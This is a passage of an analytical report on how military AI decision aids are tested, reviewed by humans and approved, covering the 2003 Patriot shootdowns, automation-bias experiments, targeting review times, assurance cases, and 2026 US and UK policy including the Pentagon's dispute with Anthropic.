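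The kind of errors a machine makes matters as much as how often it makes them. Supervisors know from experience which images are hard for people, and check those most carefully. Suppose a supervisor has time to examine a fifth of the images closely and picks the hardest-looking ones. If the machine struggled with the same images, this would catch most of its errors. But if its errors have nothing to do with how hard an image looks to a person, the supervisor will closely examine only about a fifth of the images it got wrong.

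Polished output removes another cue to uncertainty. A human analyst who is unsure may hesitate or write "possible launcher", but a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Kane and Chaudhry warn that people may defer too much to articulate recommendations with precise coordinates. A ten-digit grid reference locates a vehicle to within a metre, but it is not evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

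The Australian Army Research Centre describes a pessimistic view that soldiers may take less care to prevent mistakes the more easily they can blame a machine for them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

US Patriot batteries went into the 2003 invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

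Patriots also shot down two friendly fighters, one American and one British, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The board identified three shortfalls, although it said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The radio system that lets friendly aircraft identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared data poorly, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, crews operated Patriot under a largely automatic protocol, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

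That approach assumed a heavy missile attack, in which people might not be able to decide fast enough. Instead, the crews faced nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

Patriot's error rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per engagement or per friendly aircraft observed. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly-fire incidents at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven. But the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million. A crew could therefore watch the system classify aircraft correctly for years, even though nearly one in five of its wartime engagements was against a friendly aircraft.

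The people who were supposed to catch such errors had also lost some of the necessary skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that Patriot control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

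The board recommended giving operators a larger role in running the battery and more control over it, with new software, displays and training to support this. It also recommended fixing the identification radios and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. These measures depend on one another, because an operator who can't tell which aircraft are friendly has little basis for stopping a launch. More human control could also lead to deaths in a mass missile attack, and the board expected future wars to involve missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time.

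A human crew made the decision to fire in 1988, when the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of algorithm aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. A general order to trust the machine less might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have made the *Vincennes* crew's mistake more likely.

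### Experiments with military users

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

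On the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These appear to be percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and skill at the task.

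Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same rate as the public. This figure probably overstates aversion to AI, because it seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Its base of 516 trials is close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 44%, or about 520). Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

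Cadets cared more about testing than about whether the adviser was a machine. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' attention to testing is encouraging if officers receive honest test results, but in the experiment they were responding to a label, because the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

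A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), points in a similar direction. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

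These results count against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. They are weaker evidence about unevenly reliable systems. The West Point cadets made only ten decisions, with advice that was wrong about half the time, so they had no chance to grow complacent after months of correct answers. That experiment also did not measure errors of omission. The Israeli participants approved or rejected strikes in an experiment, without wartime pressure to produce targets, and Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

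### Explanations, early experience and delegation

If more information can change how readily people approve a strike, that effect matters most when the recommendation is wrong. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, tried to build systems that could explain their outputs to users. Matt Turek, who ran it in its last years, told CSIS that the programme found an anchoring effect, in which people tend to over-trust an AI system later if their first experiences with it go well and under-trust it if they go badly.

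A unit that first uses the launcher detector in clear desert air may therefore trust it too much in snow, while one that starts in snow may ignore it in the desert. Turek suggested designing a curriculum of early interactions to set trust at the right level. He gave no figures for how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

Explanations can themselves mislead. When Gregory Allen interviewed Turek, he pointed out that a language model's explanation often bears no resemblance to what caused its answer. Turek replied that people also make up reasons after the fact. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

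Testers should therefore separately measure how an explanation affects users' acceptance of right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that without an explanation, users accept 60% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, and that with one, they accept 80% and 40%. The explanation has made the system more persuasive, but it hasn't made users better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 points.

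DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, addresses decisions with no agreed right answer, such as which casualty to treat first when medics disagree. Its researchers try to measure the traits that guide trusted human decision-makers, build algorithms with the same traits, and test whether people are then more willing to delegate decisions to them. DARPA borrowed the idea from medical imaging, where researchers can compare a tumour outline drawn by software with the range of outlines from several radiologists.

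This is a sensible way to judge choices that experts disagree about. But willingness to delegate measures trust, and people can trust a system they shouldn't. An algorithm with the same priorities as a good medic could still mistake an unconscious casualty for a dead one.

### How much time a reviewer has

A system that produces 1,000 recommendations an hour leaves a single reviewer 3.6 seconds for each. The number of reviewers needed is

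recommendations per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600.

At 20 seconds per review, the work would fully occupy 5.6 reviewers, so the force needs six. They would be busy 93% of the time, leaving almost no time for breaks, difficult cases or a sudden rush. At five minutes per review, the force would need 84 reviewers.

The best-known dispute about review time concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham based his account on the claims of unnamed intelligence officers. In the passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one officer said that staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. They did so despite knowing that the system made errors in about 10% of cases. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims, reports that Lavender's list included as many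 as 37,000 people at one point. According to Ynetnews, sources said that the intelligence unit had arrived at the 90% accuracy figure by checking a random sample.

If these figures are right and the error rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one person. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 60 times as long, but 50 analysts could finish them in about a month. Checking only the target's sex would miss every man the system wrongly marked as a militant.

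The Israeli military (IDF) disputes this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Neither a written directive nor testimony from unnamed witnesses is enough to establish what analysts did in practice.

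Kahn and colleagues, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was how much doubt to tolerate, and commanders made it before any individual review.

The United States has since used AI in targeting at a similar scale. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. They say this was more than double the tempo of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a book on Maven for a rate of 5,000 targets in a day. The table compares these rates with the campaign's average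 of about 340 strikes a day.

| Targets a day | Time for each, with one reviewer on duty day and night | Staff needed for a ten-minute review, working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 4.2 minutes | 8 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 105 |

The table shows why a small team has less time to review each target when targets are produced faster. Twenty people who each work eight hours have 160 hours between them, or less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets, even if they do nothing else. The campaign's numbers don't show that anyone reviewed the targets carelessly, because the accounts of its tempo don't include the number of reviewers or the time they took, and staff may have studied many of the targets before the war.

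More time for review would not remove every error. No one has shown that AI caused the strike on the school in Minab, but some reporting suggests that an ageing target database was at fault. If so, a reviewer who checked the recommendation against that database would have found that the two agreed, however long the check took. Finding the mistake would have required a separate source, such as a recent image or a public map.

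### Ways to strengthen the review

The most obvious remedy is to train operators on known failures, by showing them the launcher detector failing in snow, under netting and on ordinary-looking images before they form an opinion of it. Turek's anchoring effect is a reason to do this early. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit from training, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused it. Training also has to change when the model does, or operators will look for weaknesses that no longer exist.

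A confidence score can direct reviewers to doubtful cases if testers have checked it in the conditions where it is being used. The cadets' response to the testing label suggests that officers would use such information. But a bad score is worse than none because it can steer reviewers away from errors, as the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program would have done. A display could instead show the detector's measured record in similar conditions, such as "right in 12 of 40 snow images", which would also make clear how little evidence there is.

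Seeded errors are known mistakes that supervisors insert into the stream of recommendations. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If severe errors occur naturally once in 1,000 recommendations, adding 20 per 1,000 makes them about 20 times as common, so reviewers find errors often enough to stay alert. Seeding also lets supervisors measure how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 seeded errors is probably missing many real ones. But supervisors can only seed the kinds of error they know about, and software must remove every seeded target before it can reach a weapon.

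A minimum review time is easy to enforce, because software can keep the approval button locked for, say, 60 seconds. Six reviewers could then approve at most 360 recommendations an hour, so the force would have to slow down a faster system or add reviewers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so a commander can't rely on it to require a minimum review time. A locked button also doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention while they wait. Requiring them to record one piece of evidence from another source would be a better test of whether a review took place. Neither rule would work for an air-defence crew with seconds to act.

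Reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. Six reviewers have a total of 21,600 seconds each hour. If 900 of the 1,000 recommendations concern empty desert and get ten seconds each, the 100 near homes or roads can get about two minutes each. This depends on sorting the cases correctly, and the detector itself should not do the sorting, because a case it has misclassified could end up among those that get only ten seconds.

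Having analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer is probably the strongest protection against deference. Suppose an analyst is wrong on 10% of images and the machine on 5%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong on 0.5% of images. If the analyst sees the machine's answer first and accepts 80% of its errors, both are wrong on 4%, eight times as many.

An analyst who judges each image before seeing the AI's advice has to do the whole job. The analyst and the AI would also disagree on 14% of images, which someone else would have to settle. This is too slow for searching 10,000 image tiles but reasonable for the few that lead to a strike. Cadets in the West Point experiment always judged first, which may help explain why they followed so little wrong advice. Since no group saw the advice first, the experiment can't show how much the order helped.

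### When no one can check the answer

All of these remedies assume that a recommendation is right or wrong and that someone could find out which. Pfaff argues that this is true of a tool that identifies vehicles but not of one that proposes plans or predicts what an enemy intends. A plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite being based on a coincidence in the data. He uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which do not.

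For planning tools, Pfaff would therefore base trust on "cognitive fit", meaning how well the people and machines together suit the situation they face, rather than on the model's reliability. Commanders would ask whether the combined system presents the relevant facts clearly, produces plausible explanations of them, and revises those explanations when events contradict them. They would repeat the assessment in every planning cycle and look for signs that the staff's understanding was diverging from conditions on the battlefield.

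This gives the operator a more active role than approving or rejecting a finished plan. When a tool predicts an attack from the north, the staff would write down what they should see within six hours if the prediction is right, such as bridging equipment moving up, and reconsider if they don't see it. This check can expose a wrong assumption before the plan fails. But Pfaff's commentary includes no experiment or numerical threshold, so tired staff could easily persuade themselves that what they saw matched the prediction.

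He also gives up on reliability more than he needs to. Fuel, distances and timings in a plan have right answers that a program can check. Predictions can be scored as a group even when a single one proves little. If a tool gives a 70% chance to each of 100 enemy moves in exercises, about 70 should happen. Real wars provide far fewer comparable cases, and an enemy who learns how the tool predicts can act differently. A good score in exercises would therefore justify consulting the tool but not following it without question.

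## Approving, fielding and re-testing

The official who approves a system has to combine several kinds of evidence: trial results, perhaps a proof about part of the software, the design of any monitor and fallback, and a plan for the people who will use it. No formula turns these into one score. The official approves a system only for a particular use, because a detector that is good enough to help search a desert may be far too unreliable to choose what to bomb in a snowstorm.

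Engineers can set out the evidence for fielding a system in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to its supporting evidence and assumptions. British defence contractors have long had to write one for safety, called a safety case. A good assurance case also lists the findings that would defeat its claim, so reviewers know what to look for.

### An assurance case for the launcher detector

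The table gives a short, invented case for the missile-launcher detector.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector marks at least 95% of launchers and no more than one in 200 other vehicles |
| Use | Deciding which satellite images an analyst looks at first |
| Conditions | One named sensor, near-vertical views, clear air, open desert, software version 4 |
| Evidence | In a trial by an independent team, the detector missed 8 of 300 launchers and marked 4 of 2,000 other vehicles. The developer never saw the images |
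| Assumptions | Enemy launchers look like those in the trial; local traffic resembles the trial's other vehicles; the trial's labels are correct; analysts use the marks only to order their work |
| What would defeat the claim | Trial images that are not independent; a launcher type missing from the trial; new decoys or netting; a change of software or sensor |

Both results seem to support the claim. Eight misses in 300 is 2.7%, and with 95% confidence the true miss rate is below about 4.8%. Four false marks in 2,000 is 0.2%, and with the same confidence the true rate is below about 0.46%, or one in 220.

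A reviewer who works through the possible defeaters may still find a problem. Suppose each launcher came from a separate satellite pass, but the 2,000 other vehicles came from the same 300 passes, nearly seven from each. If results from the same pass have a correlation of 0.1, those vehicles provide only as much information as about 1,280 independent ones. The upper limit on false marks then rises to about 0.56%, or one in 180, and the evidence no longer supports the claim. The team can photograph more sites, or it can weaken the claim to one in 150 and ask whether the analysts could handle the extra false alarms.

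The 95% confidence covers only bad luck in the choice of images, not errors in the assumptions. If the approver thinks each of the four assumptions is independently 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 81%. The weakest assumption is probably that enemy launchers look like those in the trial. Recent intelligence on how the enemy hides its launchers would strengthen the case more than another thousand images of the same desert.

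### Approve, restrict or refuse

On this evidence, once the team has dealt with the false marks, an approver could reasonably let the detector sort images of open desert. A false mark takes up a minute or two of an analyst's time, and an image without a mark stays in the queue.

Suppose the team also tried the detector on a few harder images, and it missed 8 of 20 launchers under netting and 28 of 40 in snow. Twenty launchers are too few to give a precise miss rate, and the true rate under netting could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. But even 19% is far above the claimed 5%. The approver should refuse to approve the detector for use in snow, and warn units that an unmarked image is poor evidence that no launcher is there.

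Nominating targets for a strike needs a separate case. Its claim would have to cover the whole process, including the analyst and the second source, and state how often that process picks something other than a launcher. The trial did not test this, so the approver should refuse that use for now and say what evidence would change the decision.

Restrictions are more dependable when software enforces them. A program can check the sensor's name and the weather report and switch the detector off outside its approved conditions, whereas a tired analyst may forget a restriction written in a manual. The approval should also have an expiry date and name the officer responsible for it. Otherwise, a temporary permission may easily become permanent.

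### When to test again

An approval covers the configuration and conditions in the assurance case, so a change to either reopens part of the argument.

| Change | What can go wrong | Test before further use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A better average hides new failures | Run both versions on the same stored images and examine every new error |
| New sensor or viewing angle | The same launcher produces different pixels | Collect fresh images from that sensor and angle |
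| New theatre | Terrain, weather and civilian traffic differ | Test on local images, including local civilian vehicles |
| New enemy tactic | A rare hard case becomes common | Stage the tactic and let a red team vary it |

Suppose version 4 is right on 1,900 of 2,000 stored images and version 5 is right on 1,920. Version 5 has corrected 50 old errors but made 30 new ones, 25 of them on launchers parked beside trees. A unit that had learned where version 4 fails would now look for weaknesses in the wrong places. The approver might accept version 5 for open desert and keep version 4 for wooded valleys.

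Some changes, especially the enemy's, come without notice. A unit can watch for them by checking a fixed number of alarms. Suppose the approver expected a fifth of alarms to be false, and analysts check 50 alarms a week against another source. They should find about ten false ones. If 17 or more false alarms trigger a re-test, this would happen by chance only about once in 70 weeks. If the false share doubled to 40%, each week's check would have an 84% chance of triggering a re-test. Checking alarms does not reveal launchers the system missed, so the analysts also have to search a random sample of unmarked images.

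### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy contains some of these steps, but only for weapons. The rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. How it applies to the launcher detector depends on what the detector is part of:

- A search tool for analysts is not a weapon system, so the directive does not cover it.
- A missile that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous. The testing rules apply, but no senior review is necessary.
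- A drone that, once activated, selects and attacks launchers without further action by an operator is autonomous. Three senior officials normally have to approve it before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they must still meet the testing rules. One exempt group is supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode could fall into this group, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

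The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to limit the chance and consequences of failure. The directive sets no figure for sufficient confidence. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, so officials have to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

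The directive is similarly open about the role of people. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators decide whether to use force. A person does not have to approve every attack, since the directive provides a route for approving weapons that select their own targets. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, objected that neither this version nor its predecessor makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and that changing it would have been very significant. The phrase is flexible enough to cover both a missile-defence battery and a drone that searches for its own targets, but it gives an approver little help in deciding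 whether 20 seconds of review is enough.

Before officials approve a weapon, the directive requires them to confirm that someone will monitor the fielded weapon for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Later software changes need testing to show that they have not degraded critical safety features. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

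That list includes three of the four changes in the table above, but not a new sensor, which is mentioned only under monitoring. The word "substantially" is also hard to apply to a brittle system. The Air Force's target-recognition program failed after a change that seemed subtle to people, and an official who judged that change by eye could have concluded that the old approval still applied.

The deputy secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not refer to the separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review should still go through trials.

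The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the department 90 days to update it and requires a review every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Small Wars Journal (2026) speculated that the update might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk uses and keep a person in control of lethal ones.

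Changing the definitions could matter as much as changing the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the definitions need an update. If the department reclassified a weapon from autonomous to semi-autonomous, the weapon would no longer need the senior review, even though its software would be just as likely to fail.

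According to Mail.ru's Russian summary of a *Bloomberg* report, the Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without a public announcement. The revised principles include systems in which AI can initiate actions while a person monitors it, whereas under the earlier approach a person initiated them. They also warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human control.

### Britain's policy on dependable AI

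The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, applies to the ministry's development and use of AI generally, not only in weapons. It would therefore cover the launcher detector even if an analyst used it only as a search tool. The American directive would not cover that use.

AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists five principles that AI must satisfy: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The policy also gives guidance on ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance. According to its cover note, adopting AI quickly is essential, and it is equally important to assure leaders, staff, Parliament and the public that the ministry is doing so safely and responsibly.

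The ministry has since given each of its major organisations a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees compliance with the principles, according to UK Defence Journal. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a handbook from the ministry's Defence AI Centre that covers a system's whole life, because the system's risks and its owners' duties change over time. This suits unevenly reliable systems, since the people who approve a system at the start can't anticipate every later change.

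A policy that covers both chatbots and missiles cannot set one test for both, so each team has to work out what evidence its own system needs. In a 2026 paper, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the difficulties of putting JSP 936 into practice. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, their findings suggest that methods of assurance need further development. The appointments and the handbook show that Britain has an organisation for assurance, but not that it has stopped an unreliable system or approved a sound one.

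### American policy in 2026

In the United States, the main pressure in 2026 has been to remove delays. The Department of War's January strategy set up what it calls a wartime approach to "blockers". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists test and evaluation, certification and permission to connect software to military networks among them. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary Pete Hegseth said barriers in testing and other areas "are now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

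Under the strategy's 30-day rule, as Holland & Knight describe it, suppliers must make it possible for the department to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. The rule does not require the department to deploy those models, so an approver could still insist on keeping an older, better-tested one. The approver would have to resist some pressure, though, because the strategy also orders monthly reports on how fast its leading projects deploy AI, and re-testing would make a project look slower.

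Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not a statute, so the board appears able to waive at least some of the directive's testing requirements. Congress has set other requirements in law that the board cannot waive. Federal law has long required realistic operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production. The defence authorisation act for 2026 adds binding requirements for AI. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* lists these as cybersecurity frameworks, assessment teams drawn from several parts of the department, and sandboxes (isolated computer environments where staff can try out models). Providing a sandbox does not oblige anyone to delay a system that performs badly in it.

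The department also has fewer independent testers. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to 46 people, about half its earlier size, arguing that some of its work was redundant. Directive 3000.09 relies on this office to oversee standards for realistic tests, approve the test plans of major programmes, set standards for collecting data after fielding, and decide when a software change needs further operational testing. With half the staff, the office will probably have to leave more of these decisions to the programmes, just as developers are changing their software more often.

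Trump's June memorandum put more weight on assurance. Mondaq reports that it requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and requires agencies to test it for security and reliability. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reads the memorandum, together with an executive order on advanced models from the same week, as a turn towards caution. Mondaq suggests the memorandum could also lead to a radical change in policy on autonomous weapons. Both readings are possible until the department publishes the new directive.

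KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, including some that identify targets automatically. Six had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Defense Department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without that monitoring, a force may not learn that a system needs re-testing.

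Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these gaps are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The GAO also found a shortage of staff. In 2023 the division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people, but by February 2026 it had filled only three posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

Since August, policy has tightened in some areas and loosened in others. An instruction that took effect on 8 September tightened the rules for software that developers write with AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and that a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which lets the department find software written with a model if that model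 turns out to be faulty.

Three weeks later, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approval of systems that stop hostile drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers must issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. They must also use relevant approvals and test results from other services.

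The department's statement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, rules out a second weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This avoids needless repetition, but if one service tests a system in Arizona and another installs it in Alaska, someone has to recognise that snow may be a material change. The memorandum also requires a written reason for every refusal. The statement mentions no such requirement for approvals, which could make approving a system easier than refusing it.

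Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the services' drone programmes by 1 October 2027. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports near-term deadlines for guidance to the forces, career fields, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but none for testing.

A Senate bill would authorise a similar command with its own power to run operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would then both champion drones and judge whether they work. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as uncertain in December. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*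 that Senator Mark Kelly added a separate provision to the defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether a supplier may rule out a use because its product is too unreliable. Anthropic considered today's models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and, as TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports, would not let the department use Claude for them. (It also ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, for other reasons.)

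The department replied that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* sets out both positions. The department's reply is about who decides, and does not contradict the company's claim about reliability. A government has good reason to want the final say over its own weapons, especially when only its officials know the details of a mission. But a use can be lawful even if the system is not reliable enough for it, so an approver should weigh a supplier's warning about its own product as evidence, whoever makes the final decision.

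After the talks failed, the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She wrote that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than "any other 'black box' artificial intelligence model", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

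On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Both cases were about how the department had treated the company, so neither settled whether any model is fit to control a weapon.

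The appeals court's concern does matter for assurance, because trial results no longer hold if the supplier can change the model afterwards. Trump's June memorandum requires contract terms that prevent any company from disabling or materially modifying an AI system that the government relies on. Such terms would help an approver by keeping the tested version in place. The January strategy makes approval harder, because a force that replaces its models soon after each release has to keep gathering new evidence.

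### Speed or assurance first

Delay can cost lives, and it is possible to compare that cost with the value of a test. Suppose a system that works would save s lives a month, a test would take m months, and there is a probability p that the system has a serious hidden flaw. The test would find the flaw with probability q, and fielding the flawed system would cost L lives. If a flawed system would save nobody, waiting for the test saves lives on average when

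p × q × L > (1 − p) × s × m.

With s = 2, m = 3, p = 10% and q = 70%, waiting is worthwhile only if the flaw would kill more than about 77 people. If p is 30%, the figure falls to 20. A drone jammer at a base under daily attack may save many lives and have few ways to kill anyone, so by this calculation it is better to field it early. A system that selects targets in a city could kill far more than 20 people by repeating one error. Nobody knows p in advance, and people who want different answers will tend to choose different values, but they can use the formula to see where they disagree.

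Advocates of fielding systems quickly also argue that using a system reveals failures that trials miss. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are setting up the new command, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. They promised not to declare systems ready on paper.

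Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, has defended failure in similar terms. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen uncrewed boats running the company's software had failed during a US Navy exercise. Anduril answered that such problems are normal in weapons development, and that it tests constantly, fails often and improves. This is a reasonable defence of failures in a trial, which is meant to expose them, provided that nobody gets hurt and the buyer sees the results. It is much weaker for a system already in service, where failures can harm soldiers or civilians.

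Combat use also teaches little when nobody can see the outcome. A crew that fires at a drone usually knows within seconds whether it hit. An analyst whose detector misses a launcher may never find out, and a pilot who bombs a fuel truck may report destroying a launcher. The argument for learning through use is therefore convincing for interceptors but much less so for target identification, even if the software in both is equally brittle.

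The other reason for haste is that rivals might field military AI first, but Chinese military writers have doubts about it too. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study for CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in war. Many of the defence experts who wrote them worried that AI systems were not trustworthy enough for combat, and that China lacked good military data. Published articles are an imperfect guide to what an army does, and these predate the latest models. Still, they suggest that a rival's forces may face the same problem, so slower American approval would not necessarily mean that a rival gets a working weapon first.

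Advocates of assurance reply that a failure can do harm beyond the mission in which it occurs. The same *Wall Street Journal* report said that Ukrainian forces stopped using one of Anduril's attack drones in 2024 after it crashed and missed its targets. When troops don't know which conditions make a system fail, they can't avoid them, so the only safe response may be to stop using it altogether. A tested restriction, such as "not in snow", gives them a reason to keep using it in other conditions. Fielding a system before its limits are known can therefore delay its adoption.

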